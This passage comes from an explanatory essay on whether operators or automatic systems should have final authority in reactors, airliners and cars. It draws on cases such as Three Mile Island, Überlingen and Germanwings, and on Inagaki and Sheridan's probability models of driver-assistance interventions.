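No instrument measured the water level in the core, so the operators watched the level in the *pressuriser*, a tank partly filled with steam that regulates the reactor's pressure. They had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill with water, because without a cushion of steam the pressure can swing violently. Its level was rising, which seemed to mean that the reactor had too much water, but water was boiling elsewhere in the system and pushing up into the pressuriser on its way out through the open valve.

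About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, the operators shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Even if all that water boiled away, it could carry off only about 17 megawatts. By the formula above, the reactor was still producing about 50 megawatts then and about 30 an hour later. The steam generators could remove some of the difference for a while, but water was leaving through the valve faster than the operators were replacing it. The leak continued for more than two hours before someone stopped it by closing a second valve. By then the top of the core had been out of the water for some time, and about half the core eventually melted.

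President Carter's commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have remained relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It also criticised their training, their procedures and the layout of the control room. The operators were not unusually careless, since a crew at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake eighteen months earlier. That crew also faced a relief valve stuck open and a rising pressuriser level, and cut back the injection. The fuel survived because the reactor was at low power and the crew found the open valve in about 20 minutes. As with the signal outside Paddington that drivers kept passing at red, a repeated mistake by trained people suggests that something in how the plant's condition was presented to them was leading them to make it.

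Three Mile Island is the best evidence for giving machines final authority. The automatic equipment detected a loss of water and began the right response, which didn't depend on identifying the cause, while the operators still had the wrong explanation. A lock that kept the pumps running for the first hour would probably have saved the core.

The NRC did not impose such a lock, so operators kept the authority to stop the pumps. In April 1979 it told operators of plants of the same make to leave automatically started injection running until the reactor's water was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point, among other conditions. Plants added displays of this margin, which operators could use to judge when it was safe to stop the pumps, and indicators that showed whether a relief valve was actually open. Companies also rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to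 symptoms, such as too small a margin to boiling, without first identifying the fault.

### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse had a more serious accident on 9 June 1985. One of the two main pumps that fed water to the steam generators failed, and the reactor tripped about half a minute later. Valves in the steam lines then closed spuriously and cut off the steam that drove the other pump. The water in the steam generators began to boil away, so the plant was losing its usual means of removing decay heat.

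The plant had a protection system that would start auxiliary feedwater pumps when the water level in a steam generator fell too low. The system also guarded against a broken steam line. If the steam pressure fell too far, it would isolate the affected steam generator and stop feeding water to it. An operator saw the level falling and decided to start auxiliary feedwater by hand, without waiting for the automatic signal. He pressed the two buttons for low steam pressure instead of the two for low water level. The system responded as though both steam lines had broken and shut off auxiliary feedwater to both steam generators.

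The crew discovered the mistake within about a minute and reset the system, but that did not restore the water. Two isolation valves failed to reopen, and both auxiliary pumps had tripped because they were turning too fast. Operators ran to the equipment, opened the valves by hand and restarted the pumps, while colleagues started another pump. The steam generators went without feedwater for about 12 minutes, but the fuel was not damaged.

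This accident supports machine authority less clearly than Three Mile Island does. The operator was trying to do by hand what the automatic system was there to do, and if he had waited, the low-level signal should have started the auxiliary pumps without isolating anything. But the system also carried out a command that made little sense, since two steam lines are very unlikely to break at once. The rule that a manual action must run to completion once started can carry through mistaken actions as well as correct ones. People then recovered the plant by hand after several pieces of equipment had failed.

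The NRC's investigators put much of the blame on the owner's poor care of the equipment. The plant stayed shut until late 1986. Its owner changed the controls and logic of the system that had isolated the steam generators, worked on the valves and added an electric feedwater pump. These changes kept the buttons but made operators less likely to press the wrong one and reduced the consequences if they did.

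### Thirty minutes without the operator

Designers can also relieve operators of the need to act quickly. IAEA Requirement 61 calls for enough automation that operators need not act for a justified period after an accident begins. The requirement does not specify how long this period should be, but many designers and regulators use 30 minutes.

Under the rule, the designer assumes in the safety analysis that nobody does anything helpful for the first 30 minutes, and must show that the plant still stays within its safety limits. If the calculation shows that a tank of cooling water runs dry after 20 minutes, the designer must fit a larger tank or a valve that switches to another supply automatically. Some plants are designed to last much longer without operator action. Westinghouse, for example, designed its AP1000 reactor to cope with the accidents in its safety analysis for 72 hours.

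The 30-minute period gives operators time to find out what is wrong, but it does not forbid them to act. Operators at Three Mile Island cut back the cooling less than five minutes into the accident, and an operator at Davis-Besse pressed the wrong buttons after about six. A plant that could have stayed safe for 30 minutes without operator action would still have been vulnerable to both errors, because the rule protects only against operators failing to act.

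### Reactors that need no operator

A newer American rule also deals with harmful actions. Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026 (NRC, 2026), offers an alternative way to license new reactors, including those not cooled by ordinary water. The Code of Federal Regulations now divides plants licensed this way into two classes. Safety in an accident may depend partly on what operators do in an *interaction-dependent-mitigation facility*, but must not depend on it in a *self-reliant-mitigation facility*.

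To qualify as self-reliant, a plant must meet its safety criteria in the analysed accidents without counting on any human action. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* also requires the plant to rely only on safety features that credible human errors "of commission or omission" cannot disable. An error of omission is a failure to do something necessary, which the 30-minute rule already covers. An error of commission is a harmful action, such as shutting off the injection at Three Mile Island. Designers can meet this requirement with inherent safety features or with engineered protections against human error.

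A member of the public asked the NRC to add digital software and controls to that list. NRC (2026) refused because the rule calls for highly robust mechanisms. Software might still be part of an engineered protection, but a plant would not qualify for the lighter regulation just because a computer stood between the operator and the equipment. The most trusted protections under Part 53 therefore rely on gravity or the natural circulation of water, so neither a person nor a computer has to make the right decision.

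NuScale Power's 77-megawatt reactor module, which the NRC approved in May 2025 under older rules, is an example of such a design. The module sits in a large pool of water. When the module loses electrical power, its control rods drop and valves move to positions that let water circulate and carry heat to the pool without pumps. The company says the module can stay cool without operator action, electrical power or added water.

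The NRC expects that many designers will limit the human role in this way and meet the self-reliant criteria. It also notes that some want to combine the operator's job with other work on the site, so the operator may not always be at the controls or within earshot of an alarm. Licensing is also simpler, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally licensed reactor operators* grants a general licence to anyone whose job at such a plant may involve working the controls, provided they observe its restrictions. The NRC must still approve their training and examinations. Part 53 is only months old, so there is no operating record to show whether the criteria exclude harmful errors.

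Operators still keep some authority. The Code of Federal Regulations requires both classes of plant to let licensed operators shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are working. When a plant adjusts its output automatically to match demand, an operator, a control system or a cautiously set protection system must be able to block a demand that could make the plant unsafe. The NRC also softened one criterion after a commenter objected that it seemed to exclude people from every layer of protection. The agency did not want to discourage useful help from operators, so the final text requires only that adequate protection not depend on any important human action.

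In an emergency, a plant may even depart from its licence conditions if immediate action is needed to protect the public and no action within those conditions would obviously protect people as well. A licensed operator must approve the departure first. Part 53 can list the accidents that a reactor must survive without help, but it still provides for someone on hand with the authority to deal with an accident that nobody has analysed.

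## The case for leaving the final say with the operator

The argument for leaving the final say with the operator starts from the fact that a protection system guards only against accidents its designers foresaw. Much of this argument comes from aviation, where a crew in trouble cannot stop to work out what to do next, as a train driver can.

### Billings's principle

Charles Billings, who studied pilots and automation at NASA, made it his first principle in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) that "the human operator must be in command". To command a flight, pilots must stay involved in it, and for that they need information. They must also be able to check what the automation is doing, so it must behave predictably. Billings knew that pilots make mistakes and wanted the automation to monitor them too, but under his principle the pilot decides when the two disagree.

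Billings gives three main reasons. One is that designers cannot foresee every situation. He cites a 1989 failure that nobody had predicted, in which an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems, leaving the crew without normal flight controls. They steered by varying the thrust of the other two engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing at Sioux City.

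Sensors and computers can also be wrong. Some propeller aircraft had a device that sensed a loss of thrust and turned the failed engine's blades edge-on to the wind to reduce drag. According to Billings, several accidents followed when such devices shut down working engines. He also criticised electronic engine controllers that cut an engine to idle when they detected that it was turning too fast, whether or not the other engines were running. Pilots could not disable this feature, so if a twin-engine aircraft had already lost one engine, a false reading could cut the other to idle.

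The third reason is responsibility. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls Billings arguing that people will hold the air traffic controller responsible in the end, and that nobody can be responsible for something without having full authority over it.

Sioux City shows that people can do things no designer provided for, but not how often they do harm with the same freedom. The operators at Three Mile Island also had the final say, and they used it to cut off the cooling water. Billings allowed for exceptions when he advised designers not to stop pilots from exceeding normal limits in an emergency "without truly compelling reasons". Inagaki and Sheridan later built a probability model to show that such reasons exist.

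### Matching authority to responsibility

The designers of HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars and trucks, added ability to Billings's pairing of authority and responsibility. Their rule amounts to

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should be held responsible for something they had no authority to control, or be given authority over something they cannot control. Billings's argument requires only the first principle. The second weakens it whenever the operator is too slow, asleep or badly confused. A motorist half a second from a collision, for example, has the authority to brake but cannot do so in time.

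When operators have more responsibility than authority, that is not always a reason to give them the final say. Designers can give them more authority, but lawmakers can instead make someone else responsible, such as the manufacturer.

Road traffic law originally took the same position as Billings. Article 8 of the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) says that every moving vehicle must have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. Article 13 adds that drivers must keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances, so that they can take proper care and carry out any manoeuvre required of them. HAVEit's designers had to work within laws of this kind. Their vehicle could take over when an emergency left the driver too little time to react, but the driver could still override it. The designers admitted that this broke their own rule, because it left authority with a driver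 who was unable to use it.

Governments have since loosened the principle. An amendment that took effect in 2016 accepts driver-assistance systems that meet international technical rules or that the driver can override or switch off. In January 2022, the United Nations recorded the acceptance of a further change, Article 34 bis, which allows an automated driving system to satisfy the requirement for a driver if it complies with national rules on vehicles and their operation. The UK government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021) defines such a system as one that steers, watches the road and responds to events on a sustained basis. Each country still decides whether to allow vehicles with these systems on its roads.

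### The skill that emergencies demand

Operators also need practice for their authority to be useful. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why they may not get it. Designers automate whatever they can, partly because they consider operators unreliable, and leave people with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, often including emergencies. Taking over in an emergency requires practised skills and a current understanding of the process, and someone who has mostly watched a display may have neither. People also struggle to pay attention for long when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

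The loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 fits her description. Ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic at night, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft, and the crew never recovered it. All 228 people on board died. The crew had been given full control just when the automation's data had failed, and they had little practice in flying by hand at that height.

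Bainbridge's argument therefore supports giving operators plenty of routine work. It counts against automating that work while relying on operators to have the final say, because they will gradually lose the ability to use it. The argument is much weaker against train protection, which leaves drivers to drive and steps in only near a limit. The University of Illinois' *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness* describes a prototype that divides the work similarly. The pilot flies while the automation monitors and helps when needed, which reverses the usual arrangement in airliners. This would keep pilots in practice, but the designers would still have to decide whether a pilot could refuse the help.

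### Salem

The two breaker failures at Salem in February 1983 are the clearest nuclear example of operators doing what the automatic system failed to do. On 22 February the reactor was starting up at 20 per cent power when it lost part of its electrical supply and the water level in the steam generators fell quickly. The protection system signalled a trip, but neither breaker opened. Operators who had seen the falling level tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later.

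The operators did not realise that the automatic trip had failed. The investigation concentrated on why they had needed to trip the reactor, and the plant started up again. On 25 February, at 12 per cent power, the water level fell too low and both breakers failed again. The operators tripped the reactor after 25 seconds, or about 30 according to an NRC bulletin to other plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* reports that control room indications and computer data had shown the first failure, and that the NRC fined the owners $850,000, then its largest fine.

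The manual trip worked because it had a second way to open the breakers. The automatic signal cut the current to a coil in each breaker, which should have released a latch, but the latch mechanism stuck. The manual switch cut that current too, but it also sent current to a second coil, the *shunt trip*, which opened the breaker. Without the shunt trip, the manual switch would have relied on the same sticking mechanism.

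A later risk analysis, NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, shows how much depended on the operators. It assumes a one-in-ten chance that they would fail to trip the reactor by hand. If they did fail, its other figures imply a chance of about 23 in 1,000 that the core would be damaged. The overall chance for each event is therefore

0.1 × 0.023 = 0.0023

or 2.3 in 1,000. Having operators who could trip the reactor cut the estimated risk by a factor of ten. The analysis used a general model that may overstate the danger at such low power, but this affects the size of the risk more than the benefit of a second way to trip.

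Even so, the remedy was more automation. Salem's owners changed the protection system so that automatic signals also operated the shunt trip. In 1984, after more than a decade of debate, the NRC adopted 10 CFR 50.62, a rule on reactors that fail to trip when they should. Pressurised-water reactors had to add equipment, separate from the trip system, that automatically starts auxiliary feedwater and shuts down the turbine. Some makes also needed a second, different way of tripping the reactor. The Salem case therefore supports giving operators an independent way to stop a process, which hardly anyone opposes, but not letting them prevent a trip.

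### Permission to depart from the licence

American reactor operators also have a limited legal right to break the rules in an emergency. A reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which set its operating limits and list the equipment that must be working. At existing plants, 10 CFR 50.54(x), an older counterpart to the emergency permission in Part 53, lets operators depart from these specifications and other licence conditions. A crew might, for example, connect a fire pump to the reactor's cooling system in a way the specifications do not allow.

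NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that, under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator or someone of higher rank must approve the departure beforehand. The control room crew therefore need not wait for the regulator. For plants licensed under Part 53, the Code of Federal Regulations also allows a generally licensed operator to give approval.

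The permission does not cover departures made for convenience or to save money. If obeying the specifications would force a shutdown with no safety benefit, the plant can ask the NRC not to enforce the requirement. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* distinguishes this procedure from an emergency departure. Under 50.54(x), a senior operator may approve an action that the licence forbids, but that approval does not override a protection system that physically prevents the action.

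Operators must also expect the NRC to examine their decision later, because the action has to be "reasonable". When voting on a draft of the rule, Commissioner Thomas Roberts asked the NRC to consider the circumstances carefully before punishing anyone for departing from the licence. His concern was sensible, because an operator who expects punishment for a good-faith mistake may follow the licence even when it no longer fits the emergency.

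### Boeing's soft limits and Airbus's hard ones

Some airliner controls are designed around one view and some around the other. MITRE's *Lessons Lost Automation in Aviation Guidelines* (2021) recounts that a 1976 review by a researcher named Edwards listed "unclear philosophies" of the partnership between people and machines among the problems of aircraft automation. Boeing and Airbus have since developed clear but different philosophies.

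On an Airbus with electronic flight controls, computers interpret the pilot's sidestick movements. In normal flight, they prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, stalling the aircraft, or loading the wings beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity. Pilots can get past these hard limits only by switching off some of the computers, although certain failures also remove them. The Boeing 777 has soft limits. If the pilot banks beyond 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can push harder and keep turning.

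Boeing argues, much as Billings does, that the pilot is the final authority and may one day need to exceed a limit for a reason that no engineer foresaw. Airbus argues that hard limits help pilots in an emergency, because they can pull the stick fully back at once without worrying about stalling or breaking the aircraft.

A simple calculation shows what each maker gives up. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 20 degrees and 150 metres per second when the pilot sees the ground and pulls up. If its speed stays constant, the height it loses before levelling out is roughly

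h = v²(1 − cos 20°) / (g(n − 1))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the load on the wings, in g. Airliner wings must withstand 1.5 times their limit load without breaking, which in this case is 3.75 g.

| Load during the pull-up | Height lost |
|---|---|
| 2 g, by a pilot wary of overstressing the aircraft | 138 metres |
| 2.5 g, the hard limit | 92 metres |
| 3.75 g, the most the wings must withstand | 50 metres |

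A hard limit uses 46 metres less than a wary pilot would, but 42 metres more than a pilot willing to risk the wings. The better design therefore depends on what pilots actually do when frightened and how often those 42 metres matter.

Billings preferred soft limits, pointing out that hard limits put designers, rather than pilots, "in the position of ultimate command". Fighter designers had split over the same choice. The American F-16 had hard limits, while the Soviet MiG-29 let pilots go further as the aircraft became harder to fly. But the incidents that Billings cites do not settle whether soft limits are better. In one, the crew of a modern wide-body had to bank abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision, which the hard limits on an Airbus would also have allowed.

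Billings's better evidence is that pilots have exceeded the permitted load several times and nearly always recovered the aircraft, though with damage. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and the crew pulled roughly 5 g to recover. A hard limit of 2.5 g might have made that recovery impossible. But the aircraft fell because it rolled over while the crew were dealing with an engine problem, and a hard limit on bank angle might have prevented the roll. Billings accepted that such emergencies are too rare to provide much evidence for either philosophy.

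### Überlingen

A mid-air collision over southern Germany is harder to explain for those who would leave the final say with the operator. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals between two aircraft and selects opposite manoeuvres, so that one climbs and the other descends. TCAS only advises the pilots, who fly the manoeuvre themselves.

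The controller in Zurich, working alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb, while the 757's TCAS issued one to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the 757's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board. If TCAS had flown both aircraft and the crews had been unable to override it, the aircraft would very probably have missed each other.

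Defenders can reply that the Tupolev's crew had the authority to decide but not the information to do it well. The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given either crew, so the system failed Billings's test that each part should know what the others intend. German investigators also found that the rules and manuals gave conflicting guidance on whether to follow TCAS or the controller. The crew's mistake was understandable, and it had a precedent. In January 2001 a Japan Airlines captain also followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. He came close to hitting another of the airline's jets, with 677 people aboard the two aircraft, but saw it and dived at the last moment.

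These replies explain the mistake, but the remedy still reduced the crew's discretion. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, made clear that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise. Pilots still fly the manoeuvre and may refuse it if it would endanger the aircraft. Airbus later offered an autopilot that flies the manoeuvre, though pilots can disconnect the autopilot. The crew keeps final authority but now has very few good reasons to overrule TCAS.

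### Germanwings 9525

Billings assumed that pilots want to land safely. On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

Airbus's hard limits made no difference, because the aircraft never stalled, banked steeply or overloaded its wings. The ground-proximity alarm sounded, but it could only warn. The cockpit door was also a hard protection, which regulators had required after the attacks of September 2001 to keep hijackers out. Crew members outside could enter an emergency code, but anyone inside could block it for five minutes at a time. This allowed the man inside to keep control of the aircraft by locking out the captain,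 who was legally in command throughout.

Some people have proposed aircraft that could lock a dangerous pilot out of the controls, either by flying themselves or by letting someone on the ground take over. The main objection is that a computer would have to recognise bad intentions from the flight path. In 2009 Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed an Airbus on the Hudson River in New York after birds disabled both engines, and all 155 people survived. A computer that resisted any descent away from a runway might have interfered with that landing. False data, which caused violent dives on Qantas flight 72 in 2008, could also trigger a lock-out, and a link that let people on the ground take control would give hackers a target.

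Numbers make the objection more precise. Let p be the chance per flight that a pilot deliberately crashes the aircraft, s the share of those crashes that a lock-out would prevent, and f the chance per flight that the lock-out itself causes a crash. If all these crashes are equally deadly, the lock-out saves lives only if

f < s × p

Suppose a pilot deliberately crashes one flight in 100 million, and the lock-out would prevent 80 per cent of those crashes. To prevent more crashes than it causes, the lock-out must cause fewer than one in 125 million flights. Certification standards already require catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, so the target is possible in principle. But no manufacturer could fly enough tests to confirm it, and a calculation of how often parts fail might miss a case like the Hudson landing, in which the lock-out would do the wrong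 thing while working as designed.

People who want the operator to have the final say prefer to add another person. Within days of the crash, Europe's aviation regulator recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times. French investigators focused on medical checks, because a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for Lubitz two weeks before the crash and nobody had told his employer. A second person might have opened the door for the captain, but might fail to stop a determined pilot near the ground. In 2016 the regulator let airlines drop the two-person rule if they assessed the risk and found other ways to manage it.

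## The case for shifting authority with the situation

Inagaki and Sheridan object to applying Billings's principle without exception. A person can fail to notice something, notice it but misread it, or understand it but not foresee what will follow. Even someone who avoids these errors may run out of time. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that in such cases the machine may have to take over temporarily without a human instruction. They call this *machine-initiated trading of authority*.

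Their examples come from driving, where the argument for human command is weaker than in aviation. Billings thought that the user almost always knows more than the machine about the state of the world. Inagaki (2008), in *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, replies that this depends on the user, since most motorists receive no training after they get a licence. Airline pilots, by contrast, must keep proving their competence. Inagaki (2015), in *Human-Machine Collaboration in Automated Driving*, points out that a car that waited for orders as a crash approached would respect the driver's authority but do nothing to prevent the crash.

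Inagaki and Sheridan's paper deals with two kinds of driver error, which match the errors of omission and commission in the American reactor rules. A driver may fail to brake when the car ahead slows sharply, or may start to change lanes in front of a faster car. The machine must brake for the driver in the first case and prevent the lane change in the second. Inagaki sees no serious objection to giving a machine the authority to act for someone who cannot, but he calls the authority to prevent an action controversial.

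### When the driver fails to brake

In the model, a computer monitors the traffic and, if it classifies the situation as unsafe, checks whether the driver is responding. U means that the situation really is unsafe, and S that it is safe. A means that the driver is taking the relevant action, here braking, and NA that the driver is not. Quotation marks indicate the computer's assessment, which may be wrong. P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer detects an unsafe situation, and P("NA"|NA) is the probability that it detects a driver who is not braking. P(IA|warning) is the probability that a driver who hears a warning initiates the action.

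If the computer only warns, the probability of preventing the accident is

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

If it applies the brakes itself, the probability is

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

Suppose the computer makes each of its two judgements correctly 99 per cent of the time and drivers respond to 80 per cent of warnings. Warnings would then prevent about 78 per cent of the accidents (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.8), and automatic braking would prevent about 98 per cent (0.99 × 0.99). In 1,000 emergencies that drivers had missed, automatic braking would prevent nearly 200 more crashes than warnings would.

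Automatic braking can never do worse in this comparison, because the factor it leaves out cannot exceed 1. This result follows from the structure of the model, whatever drivers are like. The model also assumes that the two judgements fail independently and that braking prevents the crash once it begins, which may not be true on a wet road.

The computer's mistakes matter more for the argument. It might miss the fact that the driver is already braking, with probability P("NA"|A), but a car can easily sense its own brake pedal, and the driver would only feel the car slow a little harder than expected. It is much worse if the computer takes a safe situation for an unsafe one. The probability of a wrongful intervention when the driver is rightly not braking is

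P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA)

This is the same for a warning as for automatic braking, but a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

The computer can make fewer of these mistakes by waiting for more information. As on the railways, a system that brakes can wait longer than one that warns, so its false alarm rate could be lower in practice, although Inagaki and Sheridan's formulas use the same rate for both.

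### When the driver starts to change lanes

For the lane change, the computer works in the opposite order. It first looks for signs that the driver is about to move, and only then checks whether the next lane is clear. A now means that the driver is starting a lane change, and U means that a faster car makes the change unsafe. P(BO|warning) is the probability that the driver breaks off the manoeuvre after a warning, and P(BO|soft protection) is the probability that the driver does so when the steering wheel stiffens. The probabilities of preventing the accident are

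warning: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)

soft protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)

hard protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

Recognising a driver's intention is harder than sensing a brake pedal. A computer might infer it from how often the driver glances at the side mirror, which in one model of truck drivers gave a couple of seconds' notice. Suppose the probability of recognising the intention, P("A"|A), is only 0.9, while P("U"|U) is still 0.99. If 80 per cent of drivers heed a warning and 90 per cent give way to a stiff wheel, the warning prevents 71 per cent of these accidents, soft protection 80 per cent and hard protection 89 per cent.

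All three wrongly oppose a safe lane change with probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|S). Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that engineers can make this probability very small, because engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and because drivers differ on which gaps are safe, so no single threshold suits them all. The computer may also wrongly infer that a driver is about to change lanes. A false warning is then annoying, but a silent restraint on the steering may go unnoticed, since the driver was not going to turn the wheel.

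A driver who is stopped from changing lanes usually loses only a few seconds, but sometimes the driver needs the other lane to escape. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent human-error accidents?"), accepts hard protection if the machine's judgement is guaranteed never to be wrong. He then imagines a fully loaded petrol tanker braking suddenly just ahead. If the car cannot stop in time, swerving in front of a faster car in the next lane may be less dangerous. A computer that checks only the next lane would block the swerve, even though its assessment of that lane was correct.

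### How much a false alarm may cost

Inagaki and Sheridan describe the harm from wrongful interventions but do not weigh it against the accidents prevented. The following calculation extends their braking model and is not part of their paper.

Let p be the probability that an encounter with a car ahead becomes a danger that the driver has missed, and d the probability that the computer detects it. Let r be the share of warnings that drivers act on, and f the probability that the computer intervenes in a safe encounter. An accident costs C, a wrongful automatic braking costs W, and a false warning costs nothing. In each encounter, automatic braking prevents pd(1 − r) more accidents than a warning would, and it causes (1 − p)f wrongful brakings. It is therefore better only if

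C/W > (1 − p)f / [pd(1 − r)]

Suppose danger arises once in 10,000 encounters and the false alarm rate is 0.001. With the earlier figures for detection and response, the right-hand side is about 0.001 / 0.0000196, or 51. Automatic braking is better only if an accident is at least about 50 times as harmful as a wrongful intervention. It easily meets this condition if a wrongful intervention merely startles people. But if more than about one in 50 wrongful interventions caused a rear-end collision as serious as the accident braking is meant to prevent, a warning would be better.

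The threshold changes a good deal with the assumptions, here altered one at a time.

| Assumption | An accident must cost at least |
|---|---|
| As above | 51 wrongful interventions |
| Drivers act on 95 per cent of warnings | 204 |
| Drivers act on 50 per cent of warnings | 20 |
| Danger arises once in 100,000 encounters | 510 |
| False alarm rate of 0.0001 | 5 |

Automatic action is harder to justify when danger is rare, even with an accurate detector. In the original example, the computer detects 99 per cent of real dangers and misjudges only one in 1,000 safe encounters, yet it intervenes wrongly about ten times for every real emergency it catches. For the same reason, assuming that false warnings do no harm overstates the value of warnings. Drivers who hear ten false warnings for every true one will probably stop acting on 80 per cent of them, and the case for automatic braking improves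 as they respond less.

### Drivers in a simulator

Inagaki and his colleagues at the University of Tsukuba tested both kinds of support in a driving simulator. *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) describes an experiment with ten students aged 21 to 24, eight men and two women, who drove regularly. The students drove at about 80 km/h on a motorway while answering a simple sum every three seconds, which made it harder to keep track of the traffic.

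In one scenario, roadworks closed the driver's lane while a faster car approached in the blind spot. In the other, a car cut in from the overtaking lane and braked sharply. Each driver faced each scenario twice without help, twice with spoken warnings and twice with automatic action. The automatic action cancelled the driver's steering in the first scenario and applied the brakes in the second.

| Crashes | No support | Warning | Automatic action |
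|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes into a faster car's path | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Car cutting in and braking | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

After driving with each kind of support, the students rated it on a ten-point scale. They rated warnings and automatic action about equally effective in both scenarios, and accepted automatic braking as readily as a warning. But they were significantly less willing to accept the steering intervention. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007) apparently report the same experiment in *Support by Warning or by Action*, and also found that acceptance depended on the context.

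Inagaki and Sheridan infer that people may accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that blocks what they want to do. That fits the ratings, but surprise could also explain them. Inagaki and colleagues found that participants accepted machine-initiated action as long as it could not surprise them. In *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation* (2006), Inagaki and Itoh say that participants did not always appreciate an intervention when they failed to understand its purpose. A driver can see why the car brakes behind another car, but will find it odd that the wheel has stopped working if the reason is an unseen car in the blind spot. If surprise is the problem, people might be more willing to accept a machine that gives its reason for acting as it acts.

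The crash counts support the model less than the ratings do. In the model, hard protection always prevents the accident if the computer makes no errors, and Inagaki and Sheridan say that the computer in these studies made none. Yet three crashes occurred despite the steering intervention, compared with one with a warning. The difference is too small to show that warnings are better, but it does not support the claim that they are worse. Every participant drove without support first, so some of the later improvement may have come from practice.

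Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008) later compared warnings with soft protection in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*. Both helped, but warnings sometimes failed to keep drivers safe, and soft protection could fail when drivers reasoned wrongly about an uncertain situation. For example, a driver who has just seen a fast car pass might take the stiffened steering wheel as a late reaction to that car and push through the resistance into the path of the next one.

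The computer never made a mistake in the experiments, so they cannot show how people react when it intervenes wrongly. The students accepted automatic braking, but they might have felt differently if the car had braked hard several times on an empty road.

### Automatic braking and speed assistance

European Union law now treats the two kinds of mistake differently. Since July 2024, the General Safety Regulation has required every new car to have automatic emergency braking and intelligent speed assistance. Since July 2026, the braking has also had to respond to pedestrians and cyclists.

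Emergency braking may act without the driver's approval because the driver has failed to brake, whereas speed assistance responds to something the driver may be doing on purpose. Speed assistance uses cameras, maps or both to find the speed limit. When the driver exceeds it, the car may sound a warning, vibrate or push back through the accelerator pedal, or reduce its own power. The regulation requires that the driver still be able to exceed the limit, so even the strongest version is a soft protection.

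Drivers must be able to override the emergency braking too, for instance by pressing the accelerator hard, so in law both are soft. But the braking lasts a few seconds at most, and Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, thinks it unrealistic to expect a driver to notice that the braking has gone wrong, decide what to do and intervene in that time. If the driver is distracted, the braking will usually be over before any question of authority arises.

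The legal difference also reflects how reliably the machine can determine the right limit. A car that reads a 30 km/h sign on a side road may wrongly apply that limit to the main road, and the driver can see the mistake. European trucks over 3.5 tonnes must carry limiters that hold them to 90 km/h. The limiter stops drivers from going faster even when they want to, but it uses one fixed number, like a reactor's trip set point, and does not have to interpret signs.

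Inagaki reports that Japanese authorities at first allowed automatic braking to reduce the damage from a collision but not to prevent one, because they feared that drivers would rely on it and stop watching the road. He replied that the danger of reliance depends on the system. A driver who trusts adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, can relax for an hour, but relying on emergency braking frees the driver for only a few seconds, at the risk of death. Japan began to require emergency braking on new car models in 2021. An American rule adopted in 2024 set a deadline of September 2029 for nearly all new cars to have it, but no federal rule requires speed assistance.

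### Knowing the driver, and handing control back

If authority is to go to whoever is better placed, the machine has to know what state the driver is in. *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* describes early attempts to detect this. One method counted how often drivers fixed their eyes on something for less than a second, to tell when they were distracted by mental arithmetic. For the four drivers whose results are given, it detected 59 to 88 per cent of the distracted periods and raised false alarms in 5 to 17 per cent of the undistracted ones. Some drivers' eyes moved more when they were distracted and others' moved less, so the method needed a different threshold for each group. The temperature at the tip of the nose fell when drivers were thinking hard, but also when they were nervous. A measure of the pulse in the ear took about 30 seconds to detect half of the distracted periods.

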